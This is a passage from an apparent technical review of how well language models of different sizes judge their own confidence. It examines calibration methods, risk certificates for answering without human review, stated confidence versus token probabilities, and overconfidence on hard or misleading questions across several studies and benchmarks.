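Qwen2.5 0.5B got 22.4% of TruthfulQA right, which puts the floor on its ECE at 0.276. The best temperature gave an ECE of 0.283. That temperature was $T = 100$, the top of the search range, where nearly every confidence becomes roughly 50%. The search ended at $T = 100$ for eight of the 22 combinations of model and test. Shen reports that all eight ended within one percentage point of the floor, but by the accuracies and ECEs in the results table, five did and three ended 1.5 to 3 points above it. These results are still consistent with the proof, which only rules out an ECE below the floor.

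Platt scaling can shift the scores as well as compress them, so it has no such floor. For Gemma 3 1B on ARC, the ECE was 0.687 before correction, 0.262 after temperature scaling and 0.030 after Platt scaling. The final ECE is low because the model got 25.5% of the questions right and, after Platt scaling, gives about 25% confidence to nearly every answer, much as the earlier Model A gave 60% to all of its answers. Its scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.516.

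Shen also tried isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the data instead of a smooth curve. Its ECE was about as low as Platt scaling's, but it merged a model's 20 or so distinct confidence levels into 5 on average, which leaves a developer fewer places to set a threshold.

### A certificate for acting without review

Suppose a developer wants a model to answer on its own above some threshold and pass everything else to a person, with at most 20% errors among the answers it gives. A low error rate on 200 calibration questions isn't enough, since it could be luck. Shen therefore adds a statistical certificate. For a given threshold, let $n$ be the number of calibration answers that pass it and $k$ the number of errors among them. The Clopper-Pearson bound $U$ is the error rate at which a model would make $k$ errors or fewer with probability only $\delta$:

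$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}U^{j}(1-U)^{n-j} = \delta.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, the procedure produces a bound above the true error rate at least 95% of the time. For example, if 29 answers pass and all are right, $U$ is just under 10%.

Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by luck, so Shen divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, bringing $U$ below 10% takes at least 57 answers, even if all are correct. If all 200 answers pass the threshold, the model can make at most 8 errors and still keep $U$ below 10%. Qwen2.5 14B, the most accurate model in the study, was wrong on about 8% of ARC questions, so it would make 16 errors on average. Its true error rate is below 10%, but 200 questions are too few to establish that with the required certainty.

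No model received a certificate at 10% risk on either test. At 20% risk, three of the 22 combinations of model and test did. On ARC, Qwen2.5 14B could answer 99.8% of the questions, with 8.1% errors on the test set, and Qwen2.5 7B could answer 93.3%, with 10.8% errors. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5 14B could answer 43.6% of the questions, with 14.2% errors.

The confidence scores made very little difference on ARC. Both models' error rates would have stayed well under 20% even if they had answered every question, so the certificate mostly confirms their accuracy. The threshold made a substantial difference only on TruthfulQA, where it cut the larger model's error rate from 21.5% to 14.2% but sent more than half the questions to a person. Luck in the calibration questions probably matters too, since Gemma 3 12B made fewer errors on the ARC test than Qwen2.5 7B but got no certificate.

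The guarantee holds only if future questions resemble the calibration questions. When Shen applied thresholds chosen on ARC for a 20% risk limit to TruthfulQA, all five models exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 points. Llama 3.1 8B answered 96% of the questions and got half of those wrong. Calibrating each test separately before transferring the threshold cut Gemma 3 12B's excess from 12.6 points to 0.9, but left Llama about 30 points over the limit because its confidence did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

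### Self-evaluation from 3 billion parameters to GPT-4.1

Kapikiran and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 with four open models: GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 4 E4B (about 4 billion effective parameters) and Ministral 3 3B. The models wrote free-form answers to the 817 TruthfulQA questions, 1,531 questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU, and 1,000 medical entrance exam questions from MedMCQA. GPT-OSS-120B then judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer.

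The confidence scores came from nine methods. One was P(True) on a single answer, and the other eight started from four sampled answers. Two of these eight used the probability of the answer's text, with and without a correction for length. In the rest, the model either chose its best answer from a lettered list, judged answers one at a time as in P(True), or did both in turn, a method called Hybrid. Some versions added "none of the above" to the list and counted its probability against the answer. This raised the AUROC in 26 of 30 comparisons. Kadavath and colleagues found that models choose that option too rarely, but its probability seems informative even when the model doesn't choose it.

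For their main comparison, Kapikiran and colleagues used the best of the nine methods for each model on each dataset. Accuracy ranged from about 74% for GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA to about 20% for the two smallest models on MedMCQA. AUROC stayed between 0.62 and 0.74, and the most accurate model never had the highest AUROC. They conclude that small models can judge their own answers as reliably as far larger ones.

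Picking the best method after seeing the results favours this conclusion. It gives every model nine chances to do well, which rewards luck and can hide a difference that any single method would show. A developer would have to choose a method in advance. The paper's appendix lists every result, so the models can be compared using the same method. The table below averages the results across the three datasets.

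| Model | Accuracy, single answer | AUROC, best of nine | AUROC, P(True) | AUROC, text probability per token | AUROC, Hybrid with "none of the above" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54% | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 53% | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47% | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 35% | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 31% | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

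"Stable" is too strong. The best-of-nine column spans 0.04, while P(True) alone spans 0.19. Most of the spread in P(True) comes from GPT-OSS-120B, which was at chance on all three datasets. The paper doesn't explain this. OpenAI trained the model to reason in writing before it answers, so the probability it gives to a letter without any reasoning may mean very little.

The more important claim still holds, because AUROC does not fall steadily with any of the nine methods as models get smaller. Ministral 3 3B had a higher average than GPT-4.1 on every method except P(True). By a standard approximation, each model's average on a given method is uncertain by about 0.02 either way. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 are therefore too small to interpret, but Gemma's lead of 0.06 over GPT-4.1 in the last column is probably real.

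This result doesn't prove that size is irrelevant. The models come from different makers, so better training could hide a weakness of the smaller ones. The models also differ a lot in accuracy, and wrong answers from weaker models tend to be easier to recognise, which would raise a small model's AUROC without making it better at judging its answers.

The questions may add to this. MMLU and MedMCQA are multiple-choice exams, but the prompt printed in the paper contains only the question. A question like "Which of the following is correct?" can't be answered without its options, so a model needs little insight to give its answer low confidence. The judging prompt asks whether an answer is "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe", so a correct answer could still fail on one of the other criteria.

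The smallest model, Ministral 3 3B, did worst on TruthfulQA, which tests tempting misconceptions, as the pessimistic argument predicts. Its P(True) scores had an AUROC of 0.57 there, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4.1. But Gemma 4 E4B, which isn't much bigger, also reached 0.71. Ministral's low score might reflect an effect of size that appears below 4 billion parameters, or just a weakness of that model.

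### Why the two results differ

Model size could explain only part of the disagreement between the two studies. Shen included models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, while Kapikiran and colleagues tested none below 3 billion, so both could be right if self-evaluation breaks down below about 2 billion. But the studies also disagree where their sizes overlap. Between 3 and 9 billion parameters, AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.58 in Shen's study and from 0.57 to 0.73 for P(True) in Kapikiran and colleagues' study.

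The format of the questions matters more than one might expect. On a multiple-choice test a model can be right by luck, and no confidence score can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Suppose a model knows a share $k$ of the answers on a four-option test, guesses the rest at random, and always gives higher confidence to the answers it knows. Its accuracy is $a = k + (1-k)/4$. The answers it knows outrank every wrong answer, while its lucky guesses tie with them, so

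$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{k}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{k}{a}\right) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{k}{a}\right).$$

This model's confidence perfectly separates the questions it can answer from the ones it guesses on, but its AUROC can still be poor. At 25% accuracy, $k$ is 0 and the AUROC is 0.5. At 33.7% accuracy, which is what Qwen2.5 0.5B scores on ARC, the AUROC is 0.67.

Shen's results include eight combinations of model and test for models below 2 billion parameters. In five of them, accuracy was between 22% and 27%, about what guessing would give. An AUROC near 0.5 was almost inevitable there, and it shows that the models lacked the knowledge, not that they misjudged it. Qwen2.5 1.5B, however, got 66.5% of ARC right, which would have allowed an AUROC of 0.92. It scored 0.49, so its stated confidence did fail to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

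Lucky guesses are much rarer in free-form answers, so the small models that Kapikiran and colleagues tested could achieve a good AUROC even with 20% of the medical questions right. These models are also a generation newer than Shen's.

The remaining difference is that one study uses a confidence number written by the model and the other uses token probabilities. When the written number is nearly always 90 or 95, many right and wrong answers tie, which pulls the AUROC towards 0.5. Token probabilities vary more finely. If they carry information that the written number loses, a small model could do badly in the first study and reasonably well in the second. Testing this would require collecting both signals from the same model on the same questions.

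### Stated confidence against token probabilities

In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) made that comparison with two models of about 2 billion parameters that answer questions about pictures. Each model had to pick the name of the dish in 100 photographs from four options. It saw each photograph undamaged and in 18 degraded versions, with problems such as blur, glare or poor light at three levels of severity. Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in all 19 conditions, and the AUROC of its stated confidence was mostly close to 0.5. The average probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.92 or more in most of the conditions Ferdous tabulates.

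Many of those figures rest on very few errors. On the original pictures, Qwen2-VL-2B got 99 of 100 answers right, so its AUROC of 0.92 depends on where the single wrong answer ranked by confidence. The confidence interval of 0.86 to 0.97 is misleadingly narrow, because resampling the same 100 answers can't show how a different error would have ranked.

Conditions with more errors give better evidence. With severe glare, severe blur, severe loss of resolution and moderately low light, the model made 7 to 13 errors per 100 pictures. The AUROC was 0.50 to 0.69 for stated confidence and 0.91 to 0.96 for token probabilities. The gap is large and consistent, but it comes from one model, one set of food pictures and about 36 errors. The second model, SmolVLM, rarely gave a confidence in the requested format. Its token probabilities predicted errors less well, with an AUROC of 0.77 on the original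 pictures and an interval from 0.58 to 1.00.

In very low light both signals failed. Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy dropped to 22%, slightly below chance, so by the argument above no confidence score could have separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Worse, accuracy was 77 points lower than on the original pictures, while stated confidence was only 3 points lower and token probability 6. A threshold chosen on clear photographs would probably have let most of the wrong answers through. Ferdous recommends checking the image's quality before giving it to the model. The title's "know when they are wrong" is an overstatement, because the signals missed the largest failure in the study.

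Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, tested 30 open Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 3 billion parameters or more. The models answered questions from eight classification tasks and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers compared these ratings with the probability of the chosen option's token relative to the other options. Across questions, the average correlation between the two was 0.135, a level at which one accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other.

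The effect of size depended on training. Among base models, the correlation between stated confidence and token probability tended to rise with size. The smaller ones wrote 8 or 10 almost every time, while the larger ones used more of the scale. Among instruction-tuned models, the correlation stayed flat or fell, because token probabilities moved closer to 1 as size increased and so varied less. Small models are therefore not clearly worse than large ones at putting their internal confidence into words, at least among the instruction-tuned models that people use.

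Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a lossy channel. If a model writes "9" both when its token probability is 0.6 and when it is 0.99, the reader can't tell the two cases apart. In their regressions, how widely a model spread its scores predicted agreement between stated confidence and token probability more consistently than its family, version or size did. A wider spread went with a higher correlation but also with larger gaps between the two. Telling a model that its last answer was perfect, telling it that the answer was full of mistakes, or telling it something irrelevant about a toaster raised its stated confidence every time and lowered the correlation.

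This study measures only whether two signals agree, so a low correlation could come from a good internal signal that the model reports poorly, or from two poor signals. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) offers the first, more hopeful explanation for instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that state near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time. It attributes this to "a readout failure", meaning that the model has the information but its reply doesn't convey it. Ferdous's results with glare and blur fit that explanation, but the results in low light don't.

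Stated confidence also doesn't drop when a model makes an error partway through a problem. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), four models of 7 to 14.7 billion parameters wrote a confidence percentage as they worked step by step. Around the step where the error occurred, the average stayed at about 95% for Qwen2.5 7B and 99.9% for Phi-4, the largest of the four. The experiment didn't test whether token probabilities dropped at the same point, so it's unclear whether the models failed to detect the error or detected it but didn't report it.

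Developers using a small open model can record token probabilities without extra computation, and these are worth testing before concluding that the model can't judge itself. Written confidence numbers can also be useful, as Del and colleagues' results on mathematics show. No study here shows that the gap between stated and internal confidence is wider in small models than in large ones. Ferdous tested only one size, and Zhang and colleagues found flat or falling agreement only in the larger instruction-tuned models.

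### Partial knowledge

*The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* (2026), from the machine learning conference ICML, found that models with similar accuracy often differed dramatically in calibration and overconfidence, depending on what their accuracy came from. The researchers weakened models by reducing the number of parameters, degrading part of a model's memory, cutting its reasoning short, or storing its parameters at lower precision. They also let models answer from supplied evidence. The results call into question comparisons by size, which treat a small model as a large one with less of everything.

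Partial or outdated memory produced much stronger overconfidence than either complete ignorance or answering from evidence. This supports OpenAI's example of the model with no knowledge of Māori, but also shows the example's limits. A model can be fairly safe on subjects where it has no knowledge or good knowledge, and dangerous where its knowledge is partial or outdated. The researchers describe narrow bands in which a model has lost much of its ability but kept its confidence.

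This could help explain why overall comparisons by size are inconsistent. Making a model smaller might turn some known facts into half-remembered ones, which would make it a worse judge of itself, and some half-remembered facts into forgotten ones, which would make it a better judge. The net effect would depend on how many questions of each kind a test contains. If so, a small model given a good reference document may also judge itself better than its size suggests, because its answers no longer depend on a faulty memory.

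### Estimating a number and its margin of error

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, tested confidence with numerical estimates instead of right-or-wrong questions. They asked eleven models 400 questions about personality, health and the labour market, such as what percentage of Germans are extremely high in conscientiousness. Each model gave an estimate and a range that should contain the true value with 95% probability. The researchers chose figures that don't appear word for word in published sources.

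The models' ranges contained the true value 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and the amount of reasoning, far below 95%. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same vendor. Claude Opus 4.5, from Anthropic's top tier, reached 42.6%, while Claude Haiku 4.5, the small model of the same generation, reached 9.5%. GPT-5.2 reached 20.0%, and a smaller GPT-5 model reached 14.8%. Hobor and colleagues inferred model size from product tier.

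This is the clearest advantage for large models in any of these studies, but differences in accuracy may explain much of it. Haiku's typical estimate was off by about 90% of the true value and Opus's by about 23%. If both models gave a range of 20% on either side of every estimate, Haiku's ranges would miss the true value far more often. Showing that Haiku is worse at judging itself would require checking whether its ranges are wider on the questions where its errors are larger. The models also answered different sets of questions. Haiku gave no usable estimate on a quarter of them, compared with under 2% for Opus, mostly because Haiku refused or asked for clarification.

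On average, more reasoning widened the ranges but didn't significantly change the share that contained the true value. Hobor and colleagues had more success with a statistical correction. They used 30% of each model's answers on a dataset to calculate how far its ranges had to stretch, and in most cases the share containing the true value then came close to the intended 95%. They put the increase in width at two to five times, but by their formula it is four to ten times, because the factor applies to the full width of the old range on each side of the estimate.

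This correction widens all of a model's ranges on a dataset by the same factor. Like Platt scaling, it calibrates the stated uncertainty without changing how the estimates rank by certainty.

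## Harder questions and plausible wrong answers

A model's average confidence on a test doesn't show whether it is less confident on the questions it gets wrong. Some questions are obviously hard from their wording, such as a request for a very precise forecast. Others look ordinary but have a tempting wrong answer, so nothing warns the model or the user of a mistake. If small models were overconfident only on questions with tempting wrong answers, developers could at least trust them to flag the obviously hard ones.

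### Difficulty that the question states

Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to vary the difficulty of a question while keeping everything else the same. Each question gives a person's sex and the age they have reached, and asks the model to guess their age of death and state the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Guessing within 20 years is easy for a man who is already 80, while guessing within one year is very hard if the model knows only that the person is male.

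Life tables from the US Social Security Administration give the true probability that any guess is right. Let $q_i$ be the chance that somebody who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. For a person who has reached age $a$, a guess of $k$ is within $r$ years of the truth with probability

$$p(k, r) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} q_i \prod_{j=a}^{i-1}(1-q_j),$$

where the product is the chance of surviving from age $a$ to age $i$. The best guess is the $k$ with the highest probability, and the difficulty of the question is 1 minus that probability.

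The models were also similarly accurate on LifeEval. Ten of the eleven scored between 53.0% and 54.5%, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 48.4%. Perfect guesses would have been right 56.8% of the time on average. Because accuracy varied so little, differences in calibration come almost entirely from the models' stated confidence.

On the one-year questions, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and their true chance of being right was 9.6%. On the 20-year questions they were underconfident, with 80.5% confidence and a 92.0% chance of being right.

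To measure how far each model lowered its confidence on harder questions, Michael and colleagues ran a regression of overconfidence on difficulty. A coefficient of 1 means that confidence stays the same however hard the question is. A coefficient of 0 means that it falls as fast as the chance of success. (In the earlier formula for weakly responsive confidence, this is roughly $1-\beta$.)

| Model | Type | Average confidence | ECE | Difficulty coefficient |
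|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 79.8% | 0.267 | 0.996 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 59.9% | 0.142 | 0.941 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 72.0% | 0.185 | 0.874 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 63.7% | 0.124 | 0.782 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 59.8% | 0.085 | 0.604 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 63.6% | 0.098 | 0.192 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 49.8% | 0.063 | 0.327 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 57.2% | 0.031 | 0.053 |

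Claude Haiku 3, from Anthropic's cheapest tier, was about 80% confident whether its answer had to be within one year of the correct one or within 20. Llama 3.1 8B's confidence changed almost as little, but so did that of the 70-billion-parameter version. Training a model to reason before it answers seems to matter much more than size. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the same base model, so they are the same size, yet the coefficient is 0.782 for V3 and 0.053 for R1, the reasoning model. Across all eleven models, the correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for the others.

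R1 may have had an unfair advantage because it could have memorised the life tables. Michael and colleagues used another model to look for signs of memorisation in the written reasoning and found strong evidence in 71.5% of R1's answers and 0.7% of V3's. On the 45 questions where R1 showed no such signs, its coefficient was still 0.053. OpenAI's o3 did worse under the same check. Its coefficient rose from 0.189 to 0.412, though on only 36 questions.

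The label "reasoning" is also loose, since it follows how vendors market their models. On a set of logic puzzles in the same study, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labeled a chat model, solved 96.5%, as many as the best reasoning models. Claude Sonnet 4, labeled a reasoning model, solved 45%. Gemini was probably reasoning at length and Claude probably wasn't, yet both adjusted their confidence far better than the older chat models. Newer training in general may explain part of the difference.

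Both Llama models' confidence was nearly flat, so their ECE depends mostly on the mix of questions. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, has the lower ECE because its confidence happened to be closer to its accuracy, not because it knows its limits better. On the questions without signs of memorised tables, the order is reversed, with an ECE of 0.116 for the smaller model and 0.093 for the larger one. But those questions differ between the models, and the larger model's were easier.

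LifeEval measures whether a model can turn an obvious difference in difficulty into a number, which is narrower than knowing its own limits. Nobody can predict a stranger's age at death to within a year, and the question states the required precision, so a model that fails here hasn't overlooked a gap in its knowledge.

### School levels, new problems and rare programming languages

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested three main models, all large (Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o), on physics, chemistry and biology questions at high-school, college and expert level. When Llama answered and rated its confidence in one reply, its accuracy ranged from 90% in high-school biology to 31% in expert chemistry. Adding the expected calibration error to the accuracy gives the highest its average confidence could have been, which is 92% in high-school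 biology and 81% in expert chemistry. Its confidence therefore probably fell by at most about 11 points, while its accuracy fell by 59. By the same calculation, GPT-4o's confidence fell by about 16 points and its accuracy by 61 between college biology and expert chemistry.

The school level of a question was a poor guide to how hard it was for a model. Llama got 90% of college biology right but only 60% of high-school physics. A user who relies on their own sense of difficulty could easily trust wrong answers.

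Xu and colleagues reduced the overconfidence by asking for confidence separately from the answers. One prompt showed the model ten questions and asked how many it could answer, and another asked for the answers. On expert questions, Llama's expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 17 points this way, compared with 39 when it answered the ten questions and estimated its score in the same reply. But only GPT-4o became clearly more sensitive to difficulty. Llama and Claude mostly became less confident about everything, so their ECE on college biology rose to 17 points, from 5 for Llama and 8 for Claude. The paper reports that GPT-4o's average ECE fell 58% compared with the ordinary prompt, but it uses Claude's average as the starting point. Using GPT-4o's own average, the drop is about 43%.

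The models could have seen many of these exam questions in training. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by using an algorithm to generate new yes-or-no reasoning problems. The five models tested, from GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.2 to o1, differed widely in accuracy but stated nearly the same confidence on average. o1 was overconfident by about 20 percentage points and GPT-3.5 by about 60. People who answered a sample of the same questions were right 66% of the time and 70% confident.

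Within each model in this study, lower confidence went with lower accuracy. For GPT-4o and o1, a 10-point drop in confidence went with a drop of about 25 points in accuracy. Even at 100% confidence, these models were wrong 14% to 20% of the time, so at 90% they would be right only about 60% of the time or less. A developer could still recalibrate these scores and use them to decide which answers to check. People's own doubts would help little with that decision, because human and model confidence were barely correlated across questions (0.08).

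Researchers can also vary a model's competence by changing the programming language, since models have seen far more Python than COBOL. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) compared six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 languages. The smallest were Mistral, with 7 billion parameters, and Phi-3, which the paper puts at 8 billion. The others included GPT-4o and o1. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy most in the weaker models and in rare languages such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon. The difference between languages was less clear in the two smallest models, because they did badly and were overconfident in nearly every language.

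This is what one would expect if confidence barely responds to accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that the effect could be purely statistical, and their statistics don't resolve the question. They report a correlation of 0.775 between performance and "overestimation", which they define there as the gap between two kinds of confidence rather than between confidence and accuracy. A positive correlation would mean that stronger models overestimate themselves more, the opposite of the paper's main claim. The figures for models are also identical to those for languages, including the p-value of about 0.00000002. Six models can be ranked in only 720 ways, so an exact test on their ranks couldn't give a p-value below about 0.001. The comparison of stated confidence with accuracy is more useful than these correlations.

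### Longer reasoning on harder problems

A model that writes out its reasoning can also respond to difficulty by reasoning for longer. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) examined this in two 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models, R1-Distill and R1-Preview. They sampled ten answers to each question from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and from MATH, a harder set of competition problems. On MATH, R1-Preview's right answers averaged about 2,500 tokens and its wrong ones about 6,100.

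Length is therefore some indication of an error. To find out whether the models recognised difficulty, Su and colleagues compared questions that both models always got right with questions that only one of them always got right. In most cases the models wrote more on the second group. On MATH, R1-Preview averaged 1,691 tokens on the first group and 2,833 on questions that only it always got right. The models adapted to small differences in difficulty among questions they could solve.

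The pattern did not hold consistently on questions that a model never solved. Questions that neither model solved are presumably harder than those that only one model failed, so they should get longer answers. On MATH, R1-Distill gave them shorter answers, using 6,500 tokens when neither model succeeded and 7,387 when only R1-Distill failed. R1-Preview also gave them shorter answers on GSM8K, but longer ones on MATH. The difference for R1-Distill on GSM8K wasn't statistically significant.

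Su and colleagues suggest that models may fail to notice when a problem exceeds their ability. The experiment can't quite show this, because they cut off every answer at about 8,000 tokens. Averages of 6,500 and 7,387 tokens mean that many answers must have been at or near the limit, with little or no room to grow on harder problems. The models' uncertainty about their own tokens was also a better signal than answer length. In three of the four combinations of model and test, it was highest on the questions the model never solved. Both models are the same size, so the study can't show whether a larger model would do better.

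### Humanity's Last Exam

The hardest widely used test of stated confidence is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. Each model gives an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page reports a calibration error that resembles ECE but squares the gaps, so that large ones count for more:

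$$\sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}.$$

When the test appeared in early 2025, every model had an accuracy below 10% and a calibration error above 80%. By September 2026, the best model answered 54.8% correctly with a calibration error of 39%. Models with similar accuracy can still differ widely in calibration error. Two of the next-best models scored 46.50% and 46.44% but had calibration errors of 20% and 51%.

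OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* describes GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano as three sizes of one release, so the models can be compared by size. Wizwand's *General Knowledge and Reasoning on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) text-only* lists scores of 25.3% for GPT-5 and 19.4% for GPT-5 mini. If these are the leaderboard's entries at 25.32% and 19.44%, the calibration error is 50% for GPT-5 and 65% for GPT-5 mini.

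GPT-5 mini's calibration error is 15 points higher than GPT-5's, but its accuracy is only 6 points lower. If both models had stated the same confidence, these two differences would be about equal, so GPT-5 mini was probably more confident. Adding accuracy to calibration error gives a rough average confidence of 75% for GPT-5 and 84% for GPT-5 mini. For four earlier OpenAI models whose average confidence is known, this estimate is within 3 points of the actual figure. This would be worse than equal confidence, because the less accurate model would be surer of its answers.

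Those earlier figures come from Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*. In April 2025, o3 had an accuracy of 20%, an average confidence of 55% and a calibration error of 34%. The smaller o4-mini had 18%, 77% and 57%. The larger model again had the lower calibration error, but only because it stated low confidence more often, not because it did so on the questions it got wrong. When Han and colleagues replaced each model's confidence with a random number between 0 and 100, o3's calibration error was 36%, not significantly worse than with its own confidence. They also saw no strong relation between o3's confidence and its accuracy. On easy arithmetic, where both models were about 97% accurate, o3 was underconfident and o4-mini was well calibrated.

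A comparison of two Amazon models is less clear. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Nova Pro with 4.40% accuracy and a calibration error of 80%. An earlier edition of *Humanity's Last Exam* lists the smaller Nova Micro with 4.41% accuracy and a calibration error of 84%, but only on the questions without pictures. When accuracy is this low, calibration error mostly reflects a model's average confidence.

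The way the organisers chose the questions also exaggerates overconfidence. They accepted a question for review only if several frontier models of the time got it wrong. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 60% confidence to 100 answers and gets 40 of them wrong. A test made up of just those 40 questions would show 60% confidence and no right answers. This effect is stronger for the models used as a filter, and for others that make the same mistakes, than for recent models. Errors in the answer key have a similar effect, because they mark some confident right answers as wrong. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the key's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The organisers have since started a version that they continually correct.

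### Why a plausible error keeps confidence high

Training on text rewards a model for predicting what people write, including their mistakes. Suppose that 80% of the texts that answer some question repeat a misconception and 20% give the truth. A model that gives the misconception probability $p$ has an average training loss of

$$-0.8\log p - 0.2\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.8$. This model is calibrated in the sense that Kalai and colleagues prove for text prediction, since its probabilities match the texts. It is also 80% sure of a falsehood. A smaller model that had barely learned the topic might give the misconception only 30% and spread the rest over other answers, so its mistake would be easier to detect.

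By this reasoning, more capacity can at first make a misconception worse. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) recounts that the 2022 TruthfulQA paper reported lower scores for larger models because they imitated human misconceptions. Further training can teach a model to prefer the truth, and in Shen's more recent results on the same test, accuracy rose steeply with size. But stated confidence was high at every size, so it gave little warning of any misconceptions that remained.

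A model can also make a confident error without holding a misconception. It may know a fact and still get it wrong in a particular context, and Chakrabarti cites 2025 research in which models did this with high certainty. A faulty method has a similar effect, because once a model misreads a condition in a problem, each later step can follow correctly from the misreading and give no reason for doubt.

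Michael and colleagues tested plausible errors directly with HaluEval, a set of short passages with questions and ready-made answers. About 52% of the answers were true, and the rest were deliberate fabrications. The prompt told each model that the answer was its own and asked only for a confidence. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 95.7%. Even if it gave 100% to every true answer, its average confidence $c$ in the false ones must satisfy

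$$0.521 + 0.479\,c \ge 0.957,$$

which puts $c$ at 91% or more. The same calculation gives at least 76% for Claude Haiku 3, 40% for Llama 3.1 8B and 24% for Llama 3.1 70B. These are only minimum values, so they don't rank the models. They do show that a large and fairly recent model can accept nearly every fabrication, even with the relevant passage in front of it. Some of Claude's confidence may come from the instruction to treat the answers as its own and not change them. But o3 received the same instruction and averaged 53.8%, close to the true share.

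### Errors that follow one another in a long answer

Chakrabarti makes the main case that plausible errors are a bigger problem for large models than for small ones. The study examines long factual answers, such as biographies, from eleven models in three families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. A version of Claude with web search checked each claim, and Chakrabarti estimated how the share of unsupported claims changed from the start to the end of an answer.

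The first two columns of results below are his, and cover the Qwen3 family on one set of open-ended questions. The last two are calculated from the first two.

| Parameters | Unsupported at the start | Relative increase | Unsupported at the end | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% | 9 |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 48.5% | 57% | 19 |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49% | 23 |
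| 8 billion | 21.2% | 96.6% | 42% | 20 |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34% | 15 |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% | 17 |

The largest model made fewer errors at the end of its answers than the smallest made at the start, so it is the better choice for a user who wants as few false claims as possible. Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable, because the largest model's error rate more than doubled from the start of an answer to the end, while the smallest model's rose by only a seventh. In percentage points, however, the increase was greatest at 4 billion parameters.

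A relative measure also favours models that start badly, because an error rate can't exceed 100%. The paper's most striking figure, a 39-fold growth in degradation, comes from biographies, where the 1.7-billion-parameter model started with 90.1% of its claims unsupported. Its error rate could have risen by no more than 11%, and it rose by 5.8%. This ceiling doesn't explain the whole trend, because odds have no upper limit and they also rose more in the largest model. By the figures in the table, the odds of an unsupported claim rose by a factor of about 3.1 in that model and 1.5 in the smallest. Large models seem to lose more of their initial accuracy as they write.

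Chakrabarti's explanation is that each fabrication becomes part of the text the model continues from. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was unsupported about 80% of the time after another unsupported claim and 74% of the time after a supported one, a ratio of 1.08. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the rates were about 50% and 29%, a ratio of 1.71. The larger model made fewer errors, but they were more likely to come in a run than its overall accuracy would suggest.

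What happens to the model's uncertainty matters more for self-knowledge. Chakrabarti measured it by the entropy of the next token, which works like semantic entropy but over single tokens instead of meanings, and compared it with the model's disagreement with a larger reference model. For each possible token $x$, the disagreement is

$$\delta(x) = \log p_M(x) - \log p_O(x),$$

where $p_M$ is the model's probability and $p_O$ the reference model's. Its average squared size splits into two parts:

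$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \bigl(\mathbb{E}[\delta]\bigr)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[\delta].$$

The first part is the square of the average disagreement. The second, which he calls risk, measures how much the disagreement varies across the tokens the model might choose.

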